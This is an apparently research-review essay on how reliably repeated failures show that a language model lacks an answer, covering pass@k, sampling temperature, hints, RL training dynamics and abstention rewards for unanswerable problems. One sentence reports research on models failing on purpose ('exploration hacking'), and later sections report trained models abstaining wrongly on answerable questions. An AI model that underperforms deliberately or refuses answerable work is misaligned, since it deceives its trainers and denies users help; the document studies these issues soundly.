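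It is also doubtful that p is ever exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every token some probability unless the sampling rules remove it, so any finite answer the rules permit has a positive chance of appearing, although the chance may be far too small to matter. The paper counts a question as accessible only if its success probability exceeds some small number ε. The "p = 0" in the example is best read the same way, as a chance below a limit that the trainer has to choose.

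Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an all-fail group does not imply that p is zero, and that their label depends on the policy, the group size and the sampling settings. Yet they present the label as a way to separate flawed reasoning from missing knowledge, which is a claim about the cause of failure. A count of failures can't support that claim, since Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though the model had never sampled it.

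### What the success probability depends on

A question's success probability, p, depends on the conditions under which it is answered. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) estimates p from repeated answers to prompts that contain different amounts of evidence, and treats each estimate as specific to the answering policy and the information in the prompt. Several other conditions also affect p.

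A model's chance of answering a question correctly can change between checkpoints, the versions saved during training. *The Invisible Leash* follows a model with 1.5 billion parameters through 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with 256 answers sampled for each question. On a set of olympiad problems, the share with at least one correct answer fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The final model solved 5 questions that the starting model had not, and failed 61 that the starting model had solved. Rare successes come and go by chance, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Labels made before training can therefore go out of date in either direction, as the model stops solving some questions and starts solving others.

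Temperature can also have a large effect on p. At zero the model always chooses the most likely token, so p is either 0 or 1. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured p at 16 to 38 temperatures, drawing about 1,500 samples per question at each. They tested four models on code, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. As temperature rose, p for nearly every question either started at 1 and declined, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then declined. A question that the model always fails at zero temperature may therefore be fairly easy at a slightly higher one.

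Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that models solved different questions at different sampling temperatures. Combining samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.2 solved 7.3 percentage points more questions than drawing 1,024 samples at 0.6. Part of that gain could come from drawing about 12 times as many samples, so they also drew 13,312 samples at one temperature for one model on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The extra samples produced no further valid solutions, whereas varying the temperature solved two more of the 30 problems.

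Two problems are a small sample, and one of the paper's main illustrations is weak. The model solved a problem about the zeros of a function twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the two temperatures were equally good, both successes would fall at the same temperature half the time. Orly and colleagues also find that mixing temperatures brings only modest gains over a single temperature suited to the number of samples. Chen and colleagues had found that the best temperature depends on this number. For one Codex model, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A trainer who chooses a high temperature to find rare solutions is therefore measuring a different p from the one users will get. Huang and colleagues, for example, label questions at a temperature of 0.7 but test the trained model at zero.

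The amount of reasoning allowed and the answer format also affect p. GPT-5 recalled many more facts when it could think first. If response length is capped, any longer solution counts as a failure; Huang and colleagues set their cap at 2,048 tokens. Their policy writes a draft answer, assesses it and then gives a final answer, and only the final answer counts. Of 2,454 responses with a correct draft, 55 (about 2%) ended in a wrong final answer or an abstention. A label based on the drafts would treat those 55 as successes.

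Drawing more samples from the same prompt can't show what would happen under other conditions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that the estimator assumes independent draws from the model and that repeated answers to the same prompt satisfy this assumption. But independence only means that one attempt doesn't influence another, and all the attempts still share one prompt and one set of parameters. If an awkward phrase leads the model to misread a question, it can do so in every rollout. A thousand failures would then give a precise estimate of p for that wording but no information about p for a clearer one. The experiments with first-token hints showed that a small addition to the prompt can change the answer.

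### When guesses count as ability

A trainer who draws only a few samples may mistake bad luck for ignorance. Drawing many makes it more likely that a lucky guess will be mistaken for knowledge. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, approaches 1 as k grows for any question with a success probability above zero. Across a set of questions, it approaches the share that the model has any chance of answering correctly, including those it can only guess.

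Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts, and a 99% chance in 16. For this reason *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. That limit is too high for four-option questions, which a guesser would almost certainly get right at least once in 32 attempts.

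Numerical answers are harder to guess, but a model can still guess them with enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guesser would find a given answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, and within 13,312 attempts almost always. When Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe drew that many samples, the model gave correct final answers to problems it had previously failed. They then had GPT-5 compare the reasoning with human solutions, and it judged all the new successes invalid. Similarly, a checker that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 1,024 wrong answers.

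A rule that counts a question as known after any correct rollout becomes more lenient as the group grows. If p is the chance that a single rollout is correct, a question has an even chance of counting as known at a p of 8.3% with eight rollouts, and at 1.1% with 64. Although total failure is more convincing in a larger group, a single success is a weaker reason to expect the policy to be right next time. At an answer threshold of 50%, the policy should abstain on a question with a p of 8.3%, yet with eight rollouts the rule would label it known half the time.

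Orly and colleagues' analysis shows which questions are most affected by the number of attempts. They measure a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success. Extra attempts add most to the chance of success when hardness is close to the number already planned, and they still add a good deal across a roughly 20-fold range of hardness. For a group of eight, this range covers success probabilities from about 2% to 33%. Within it, the label depends heavily on luck, whereas a group will usually fail on harder questions and nearly always contain a success on easier ones.

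Guessing also makes one of the tests in *REIN* hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues call a question "truly beyond" the model if none of 64 samples is correct, and they find that 78–83% of the trained policy's abstentions were on such questions. They apply this standard even to the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, and their figures imply that about 10% of those questions met it. Random guessing would almost never get the same yes-or-no question wrong 64 times, so the samples must have consistently given the wrong option, abstained, or contained no answer that the checker could read. A model that always gives the wrong option has a mistaken belief, which is different from having no idea. If many samples were abstentions, the test would be partly circular, because it would use the policy's abstentions as evidence that it was right to abstain.

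### Replacing any success with a threshold

In *Beyond Pass@k* (not the paper on coding agents), Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model has at least a τ probability of solving. Suppose one model has a 0.5 probability of solving each question, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per question, the first model's pass@8 is 99.6% and the second's is still 50%. Cover@0.8 ranks them the other way, with 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

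Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

When k is 1, every threshold has equal weight. As k rises, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. The weighted average threshold is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.11 for eight attempts and 0.004 for 256. Pass@k at large k therefore measures how many questions a model can solve occasionally, and is a poor measure of how many it solves reliably.

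Dragoi and colleagues apply the measure to a probability test whose answers take only 30 values. Given 8,192 attempts, the untrained model solved every question, but it solved far fewer when it had to be even modestly reliable. The choice of τ can also change which training method scores higher. On new variants of five mathematics tasks, GRPO had a Cover@0.2 of 22.7%, against 20.3% for GSPO, a related method that compares whole responses rather than single tokens. At τ = 0.8, GRPO scored 12.0% and GSPO 15.4%.

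For abstention, a natural choice for τ is the answer threshold, which makes Cover@τ the share of questions that the ternary reward favours answering. But someone still has to choose the penalty that sets the threshold, and a low τ can still give credit for guessing. A random guesser on four options has a p of 0.25 and scores 100% on Cover@0.2. The measure also requires estimating p for each question, which is unreliable with few samples. If p is 0.1, two or more of eight attempts will succeed 19% of the time, and the question will appear to pass a threshold of 0.2. Dragoi and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure checks only the final answer, so flawed reasoning that reaches the right number still counts.

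*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) sorts prompts into four regimes by how well the model answers them before reinforcement learning.

| Regime | Success probability of the starting model |
|---|---|
| Solved easily | Above 0.6 |
| Reachable | 0.10 to 0.6 |
| Boundary | Below 0.10, but pass@256 above 0.4 |
| Out of reach | pass@256 of 0.4 or less, meaning p is at most about 0.002 |

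The boundary regime separates rare success from practically none, which is hard to do with a group of eight samples. All eight fail 43% of the time when the chance of success per sample, p, is 0.10, 92% when p is 0.01, and 98.4% when p is 0.002. An abstention reward based on such groups would treat many boundary prompts as unknown, even though the model can solve them with repeated sampling.

Zhou uses the regimes to study how ordinary GRPO training affects rare solutions. Across three runs, an average of 654 boundary prompts that the starting model could solve became unsolved after training. Keeping the policy close to the starting model on prompts where that model had failed all eight attempts reduced the average to 91. These counts may be unreliable, because an appendix reports an average of only 201 prompts lost under GRPO across all regimes, which is impossible if one regime alone lost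 654. The paper does not explain the difference.

Zhou says that the cut-offs are not fundamental constants and that results should also hold for nearby values. The number of attempts matters as much as the cut-offs. With 1,024 attempts instead of 256, the same 0.4 limit would put a prompt out of reach only if its success probability were below about 0.0005, a quarter of the present figure. Sampling error also affects the boundary between the last two regimes. Zhou assigns each prompt using 256 samples, and a single success pushes the estimated pass@256 above 0.4, so a prompt is classed as out of reach only if all 256 samples fail. The 95% upper bound on its success probability is then 1.2%, about six times the nominal limit. A prompt with a wrong answer key can also be classed as out of reach, because the classification relies entirely on the checker.

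## When the search was too narrow

To find out why a model fails every attempt at a prompt, a researcher can change one condition and see whether it then succeeds. It often does when given more attempts, a hint or further training. This suggests that the model's search was too narrow, although the change may also have supplied something the model lacked.

### Prompts that fail and later succeed

The simplest way to widen the search is to sample again. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, drew 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 5,586 problems from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. For 595 problems, all 64 answers were wrong. When the same model, without further training, made 16 new attempts at each of these, it solved 4.7%, or about 28, so it could solve a few of the problems it had failed 64 times.

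Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, trained three models on 15,000 mathematics prompts and counted the prompts that never yielded a correct sample. Each prompt came up about four times in a 500-step run, for a total of roughly 34 rollouts per prompt, or half as many for Qwen3-4B.

| Prompts with no correct sample | Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with self-hints |
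|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Under ordinary GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts all fail, yet Qwen3-4B eventually solved nearly all of its prompts at least once. Either what it learned from other prompts carried over, or repeated attempts caught successes that the first count had missed. The paper doesn't report how many samples the starting figures are based on, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The last column calls for more caution because it appears to count successes that the model achieved with a hint.

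### Giving away part of the solution

Hints and prefixes widen the search more directly. Both usually require a worked solution that the policy doesn't normally see. A prefix method gives the policy the first part of the solution to complete, while a hint method describes a useful idea or a plan. The checker marks the final answer as usual, and the policy gets no help at test time.

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some rollouts succeed and others fail. For a success probability p and G rollouts, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, which is about Gp when p is small. With eight rollouts, a prefix that raises p from 0.001 to 0.5 increases the share of mixed groups from under 1% to over 99%.

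A longer prefix usually raises the success rate, so its length works as a dial for difficulty. On a set of hard MATH problems, Agrawal and colleagues' model succeeded 9.1% of the time with no prefix and 79.0% with the whole solution in the prompt. (The set seems to include easier problems than the 595, on which unaided attempts succeeded only 0.7% of the time.)

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the solution prefix as the policy improves. The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 difficult problems with worked solutions. Before training, the model attempted each of 512 problems four times with 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the solution in view, to measure the average success rate at each length. Training then started at the length where about half the attempts were expected to succeed. Every ten steps, the program compared the recent success rate with 50%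 and lengthened or shortened the prefixes to bring it closer to that target. Harder problems received somewhat longer prefixes than easier ones. During the last fifth of training, a falling cap gradually reduced all prefixes to zero. The updates reinforced only the text that the policy wrote, not the prefix.

On unseen problems from the same source, with no prefix, the model's accuracy was 22.8% before training and 30.1% after ordinary GRPO. A method with fixed prefix lengths reached 36.2%, and the adjustable prefixes reached 48.2%, all with the same training compute. The trained model also solved, in a single unaided attempt, about 17% of the training problems it had originally failed 16 times.

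That last figure is hard to interpret. The model had practised on those problems while being shown much of their solutions, so it may have learned some of the answers. Beliaev gives no matching figure for ordinary GRPO, and the model would probably have solved some of the problems in another 16 attempts without any training. The gain on unseen problems is better evidence that the model became more capable.

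Liao and colleagues' self-hinting method gives the policy a hint only after every attempt in a group fails. The policy reads the reference solution and writes a short plan, then tries the problem again with the plan but not the solution. If every attempt still fails, it writes a more revealing plan, up to three levels. On six mathematics tests, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score to 23.9%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary GRPO and 17.8% before training. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 prompts that had never yielded a correct sample. Without hints, accuracy eventually declined, apparently because the model overfitted to the few prompts it could solve. With fresh hints at each step, accuracy rose steadily.

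In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write the hints. It takes the reference solution and one of the policy's failed attempts, and proposes four hints. A hint earns more reward if it produces a mixed group and the resulting correct answers would also have been plausible without it. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 44.2% on the six tests, compared with 42.3% for self-hints and 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Training steps took about 2.6 times as long as with GRPO.

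### How much of the success belongs to the hint

A hint can give away the answer even when its author tries to avoid this. In one example from Xia and colleagues, the problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The answer is 25. Their trained model gave a hint describing the result as "just above 25", and one of eight attempts then succeeded. That success is poor evidence that the policy could have solved the problem without the hint.

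Xia and colleagues measure a response's reliance on a hint as the logarithm of its probability with the hint minus the logarithm of its probability without it. If ρ is the average reliance of correct hinted responses and p_h is the success probability with the hint, the unaided success probability p satisfies

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ).

If half the hinted attempts succeed, a reliance of 3 guarantees an unaided success probability of at least 2.5%, while a reliance of 10 guarantees only 0.002%. A weak guarantee doesn't show that the model needs the hint, because it might solve the problem another way. Reliance adds up over a response, so a difference of 0.01 per token gives a reliance of 10 after 1,000 tokens. During training, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the response's length, which makes responses easier to compare but removes the guarantee.

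Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact relation between p, the success probability without a hint, and q, the success probability with it. For each correct hinted response, they divide its probability without the hint by its probability with it, and the average of this ratio equals p/q. In principle, hinted rollouts can therefore be used to estimate p even when it is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. But a few unusual responses can dominate the average, and the paper's bound on the variance grows exponentially with the hint's length.

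Their training method uses such ratios as weights, so a success that depended heavily on the hint gets little weight. With p at 1% and q at 50%, successes get on average 2% of their usual weight, and failures get almost twice their usual weight. The proof treats each response as a whole, whereas the experiments weight individual tokens. After training on the 595 problems, the model solved 14.8% of them within 16 unaided attempts, compared with 7.0% after ordinary GRPO.

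Help during training doesn't always carry over, since a policy can learn to finish a solution it is given without learning to start one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with fixed prefixes and no correction averaged 16.4% on three other test sets, compared with 17.6% for ordinary GRPO. In a separate comparison on the 595 problems, hints from a frontier model also failed to improve on ordinary GRPO.

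### From no successes to nearly complete success

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got a model past complete failure without showing it any part of a solution. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language. The syntax and puzzles were new, so the model could not have seen the solutions before. The main experiment used 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles, each requiring a program that accepts tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

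Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero on these puzzles. The prompt explained the whole language, so the model had every premise it needed, but it didn't find a working program. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program by the fraction of tests it passed, so training could favour a program that passed six tests over one that passed two. But improvement levelled off after about 100 steps, and complete solutions remained extremely rare. They therefore used the partial scores only as a warm-up, then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking, and the trained model solved essentially all the test puzzles.

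With 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, the model made about 345,000 attempts during those 450 steps. If each rollout has a 1% chance of success, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct rollout, and at 0.1% the share rises to more than 98%. A rule that treats a group with no correct rollouts as evidence of ignorance would have labelled most of these puzzles unknown shortly before the model mastered them. Rewarding abstention at that stage could have discouraged the attempts that taught the model to solve them.

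The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial scores rose slightly and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Replacing the warm-up with practice on easier puzzles worked when the easier puzzles also involved matching patterns, but not when they involved treating colours as binary digits, although the two easier sets were about equally difficult.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such plateaus, based on a simplified transformer that can already perform each step of a task and must learn to chain the steps together. If the training problems get longer gradually, progress on shorter ones makes slightly longer ones learnable, and the model improves steadily. Large gaps in length produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. In the paper's multiplication experiments,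 some plateaus ended in a jump and others persisted. During a plateau, repeated failures aren't enough to tell whether a jump will follow.

### Whether training extends what a model can do

Sun and colleagues present their result as evidence against the widely held view that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making it more likely to produce solutions that it could already sample. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) support that view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but with many attempts the base models caught up or overtook them. The losses of rare solutions that Wu, Xuan and colleagues and Zhou found also support this view.

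Recent work supports this view for many ordinary tasks. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gains on physics and competition mathematics into three parts: finishing within the token limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the base model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts. Where the base model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing, and raising the limit closed most of that gap without training. Newly solved problems were rare, even though eight failed attempts are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem. In a human check, nine of ten apparently new steps in the trained model's solutions also appeared in the base model's samples.

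Factual questions show a similar pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall on three sets of questions before and after reinforcement learning. Trained models had a clear advantage with up to 64 attempts, but that advantage narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that training mainly makes suppressed facts easier to produce and adds few new ones.

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities comes from unfamiliar tasks. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a pretrained model solved no problems at the two hardest of five difficulty levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. This is hard to explain as sharpening, unless "sharpening" includes finding solutions that no realistic amount of sampling would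 find.

Other results are less decisive because they use fewer attempts. *KARL: Knowledge Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is unrelated to the abstention method of the same name, trained a search agent that did better with two attempts than its base model with 16. It also solved some prompts that the base model had failed 16 times and that the researchers had left out of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. In both cases, the base model might still catch up if given hundreds of attempts. But with very large numbers of attempts, lucky guesses become a problem again, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out.

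*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) explains much of the disagreement. In its controlled experiments, training improved pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers heavily. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that ordinary training needs outside structure, such as easier problems, to make progress on problems the model always fails. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated.

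The dispute affects how long an ignorance label is likely to stay correct. If training only sharpens abilities the base model already has, a problem that the base model has failed thousands of times will probably stay unsolved, and its label is fairly safe. If training can add abilities, even that label may become wrong. Under either view, a few dozen failures are weak evidence of what the model will be able to do later.

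### What each intervention separates

Success after an intervention narrows down the reason for the earlier failure, but usually leaves more than one explanation.

| Change | Success suggests that | It remains unclear whether |
|---|---|---|
| More samples from the same prompt | Earlier samples missed a rare success | The model guessed |
| More tokens for thinking | The limit was too short | The model recalled the answer or derived it |
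| Rephrasing the question | The model had misread the wording | The new wording contained a clue |
| A hint or solution prefix | The model could continue from a step it had missed | It could have found that step alone |
| Supplying the missing fact | The model could do the remaining reasoning | It lacked the fact or failed to recall it |
| Further training | The ability was learnable | The model had it beforehand |

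If a model succeeds when given more samples or more thinking, that is the best evidence that it already had the ability, provided that the answer is hard to guess, because neither adds outside information. Success after a careful rephrasing is almost as good evidence. Tests that supply hints or missing facts need a control, such as an equally informative hint for a different answer. Sok and colleagues used swapped first tokens for this purpose.

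Success after training is even weaker evidence that the model already knew a fact, because reinforcement learning can teach it new ones. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will occasionally be right, and the reward then makes that date more likely. After enough repetitions, the model may give the correct date every time, even though its first success was luck.

About a fifth of Agrawal and colleagues' rollouts still failed when the prompt contained the complete solution and an instruction to rephrase it. Missing knowledge and a narrow search are unlikely to explain these failures, so it is worth inspecting the reference solution, the answer key and the checker. A model could also fail on purpose, as Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Exploration Hacking*, so failure does not necessarily mean it lacks the ability.

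An ignorance label therefore applies only to the checkpoint that produced the failures and the conditions of the search, including the number of samples, the token limit and any help in the prompt. Someone can check, and later withdraw, the claim that "Llama-3.2-3B failed 34 unaided attempts of up to 8,000 tokens during this run", whereas "Llama-3.2-3B doesn't know" omits the conditions that could make it false. For Qwen3-4B, about 94% of the ignorance labels based on the starting model's failures would have been wrong by the end of ordinary training, whether because the model had learned or because it had made more attempts.

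## When the problem has no answer or the answer key is wrong

More samples, hints and further training help only if the problem has an answer and the checker accepts it. Otherwise every answer is scored as wrong, however capable the policy is. If the reward treats a group of samples that all fail as a sign of ignorance, it will then teach the policy to say "I don't know" about a problem that nobody could answer, or about one that it has answered correctly.

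### Four causes of total failure

An ill-posed problem has no single correct answer because information is missing, contradictory or false. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives an example adapted from a competition problem. In the original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the numbers could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, so the problem no longer has a single answer. A good response points this out and names the missing condition.

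Nobody can yet know the answer to some questions, such as which country will win the 2038 football World Cup. The right response is to say that the result doesn't exist yet, and perhaps to add a forecast. An "unanswerable" label on such a question becomes wrong once the event takes place.

A well-posed problem may have an answer that nobody has found. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, from a list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them. It would be right to say "I don't know" about the rest, but wrong to say "this cannot be determined".

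Finally, a problem may be solvable but have a wrong answer key or a faulty checker. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a mistake in the wording of one public problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as worded but not for the problem its author had intended. The right response to such a problem is still the correct answer, and the dataset should be changed.

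"I don't know" is a claim about the model, and it can be true whatever the problem is. "This cannot be determined" is a claim about the problem, so it is false if anyone could work out the answer from the information given. A policy in training can rarely say "The key is wrong", which is a claim about the dataset, because it doesn't see the key.

| Cause of failure | Right response | What would establish the cause |
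|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed problem | "This cannot be determined", with the reason | Two different answers that fit the conditions, or a contradiction between the conditions |
| Answer not yet knowable | "Nobody can know this yet" | The date of the event |
| Well-posed but unsolved | "I don't know" | A precise statement of the problem, and no accepted solution |
| Wrong key or faulty checker | The correct answer | An independent solution that someone has checked |

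### Making a problem unanswerable on purpose

One way to get reliable labels is to take a solvable problem and edit it so that it has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song built Synthetic Unanswerable Math this way. They took problems from a collection of about 40,000, mostly from competitions, and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to apply one of five edits to each.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
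| Delete key information | Leave out that the numbers on the blackboard start with 1 |
| Make key information ambiguous | Replace the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with a set of "some positive integers" |
| Impose unrealistic conditions | Change the end points of two lists of polynomial values so that the lists no longer follow their own patterns |
| Refer to something absent | State that the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15, then ask for "the previous angle" |
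| Delete the question | State that five consecutive integers starting with a have average b, and ask nothing |

The model could choose an edit to suit each problem, or make none, because a clumsy edit such as "at 25:15 o'clock" would be too easy to spot. Two of the researchers checked samples of 300 by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's, which often left the problem answerable or broke it in a trivial way. The two researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so even experts found some cases hard to judge. Up to 13% of the "unanswerable" labels may therefore be false, and the reward penalises a correct answer when the problem is still answerable.

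A correct label doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. In the paper's main illustration, a model trained on the edited problems answers "I don't know" to the blackboard question because "infinitely many" combinations would fit. In fact, the missing number can only be 7, 21, 37 or 40. The response still earns full reward because the program checks only for the words "I don't know". A model without this training assumed for no reason that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, mistakenly presenting one of the four possibilities as the only one.

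### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues used these problems to measure how ordinary reinforcement learning affects abstention. They trained four small models on solvable competition problems and tested them on unanswerable ones, with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate. All four models abstained less after training. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax.

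As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with edited ones. A response earned 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or abstaining on an edited one, and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B then abstained on 73% of the edited test problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 75%, up from 0%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model abstained on only 1%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less, though it fell by up to ten points on a 40-question competition test.

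This reward depends on whether the problem is answerable, and ignores whether the policy can answer it. Suppose the policy gives a probability u that the problem is unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it were answerable. On average, abstaining earns u and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining is better when

u / (1 − u) > p.

If the policy can't tell edited problems from intact ones, u is the share of edited problems in the training data. At 10%, the policy should abstain whenever p is below 0.11. At 30%, the threshold is 0.43, and at 50% the policy should abstain on every problem it isn't certain to solve. But a policy that recognises every edited problem has u = 0 on intact ones and should never abstain on them, however low p is. The reward therefore encourages honesty about hard problems only to the extent that the policy fails to recognise edited ones. The incentive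 to abstain too often may also explain some of the accuracy lost when more problems are edited. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45% when half of the training problems were edited, compared with 55% when none were.

Shi and colleagues argue that the training teaches models to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, because its effect carried over to factual questions. Abstention by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1% to 94% on a set of unanswerable questions such as "where are all aliens located?" However, all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that had learned to abstain on every factual question would have scored even better on the unanswerable set, so the result is weak evidence that the model abstains only when it should.

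Later models do better without special training, though they still fail often. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Abstention rates ranged from 17% for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 54% for Qwen3-14B. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it kept returning to the missing information until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the correct reason. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the flaw and answer anyway. But their prompt reveals that the question is unanswerable, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the model had noticed the flaw by itself.

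### What the benchmarks count as unanswerable

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six classes: those with no known answer, a false premise, an answer that has changed since the model's training, an answer that depends on personal opinion, missing context, or unclear intent. Some of the datasets already existed, and the researchers made others from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question.

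Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average in two models compared with their counterparts without that training. Letting models reason more raised accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. The models date from 2025 or earlier. A language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

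None of AbstentionBench's six classes covers a well-posed question that is too hard for the model. The closest is the class of outdated answers, which depends on when the model's training ended. A model could therefore recognise every unanswerable question and still guess at every problem it can't solve without losing credit for abstention. If it said "I don't know" to such a problem, the benchmark would count that as abstaining too much. High scores are evidence that a model can recognise defective questions, but little evidence that it recognises its own ignorance.

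Whether a model objects to an unanswerable question also depends on what is wrong with the question. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into five kinds of unanswerable question and gave them to four models. The models reliably objected when essential information was missing or when the question cited invented evidence, but they usually calculated an answer when the premise was impossible. Another language model decided whether each question was really unanswerable, so the labels are only as reliable as its judgement.

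### Paying for the reason

A bare "I don't know" looks the same whether the model has found a flaw in the question, given up or learned to abstain on anything unusual. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards the model for explaining the flaw. In one of the paper's examples, a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan x) = x, and the question asks for x² + y. A model that says it needs more information about x has misidentified the flaw, because the equation determines x and nothing defines y.

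For an unanswerable problem, abstaining earns 0.3, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. A small language model compares the explanation with a reference written by a larger model. For an answerable problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns −1. Every response can also earn a point for following the required format, which doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

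Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked examples of abstentions and explanations, then used GRPO on problems of which about 30% were unanswerable. On their test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share with a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 52.2% and 46.5%. Most of the improvement in explanations came from the worked examples. After training on those alone, the model explained 37.0% of the flaws correctly, and reinforcement learning without the extra reward for explanations raised this to 50.2%.

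Liang and colleagues report that accuracy on answerable questions also improved, from 48.8% to 57.2%. But a version trained without unanswerable problems reached 67.5%, so training the model to abstain lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. The final model wrongly abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for the version trained without unanswerable problems. Removing the penalty for needless abstention raised wrongful abstentions to 36.2% and lowered accuracy to 46.1%.

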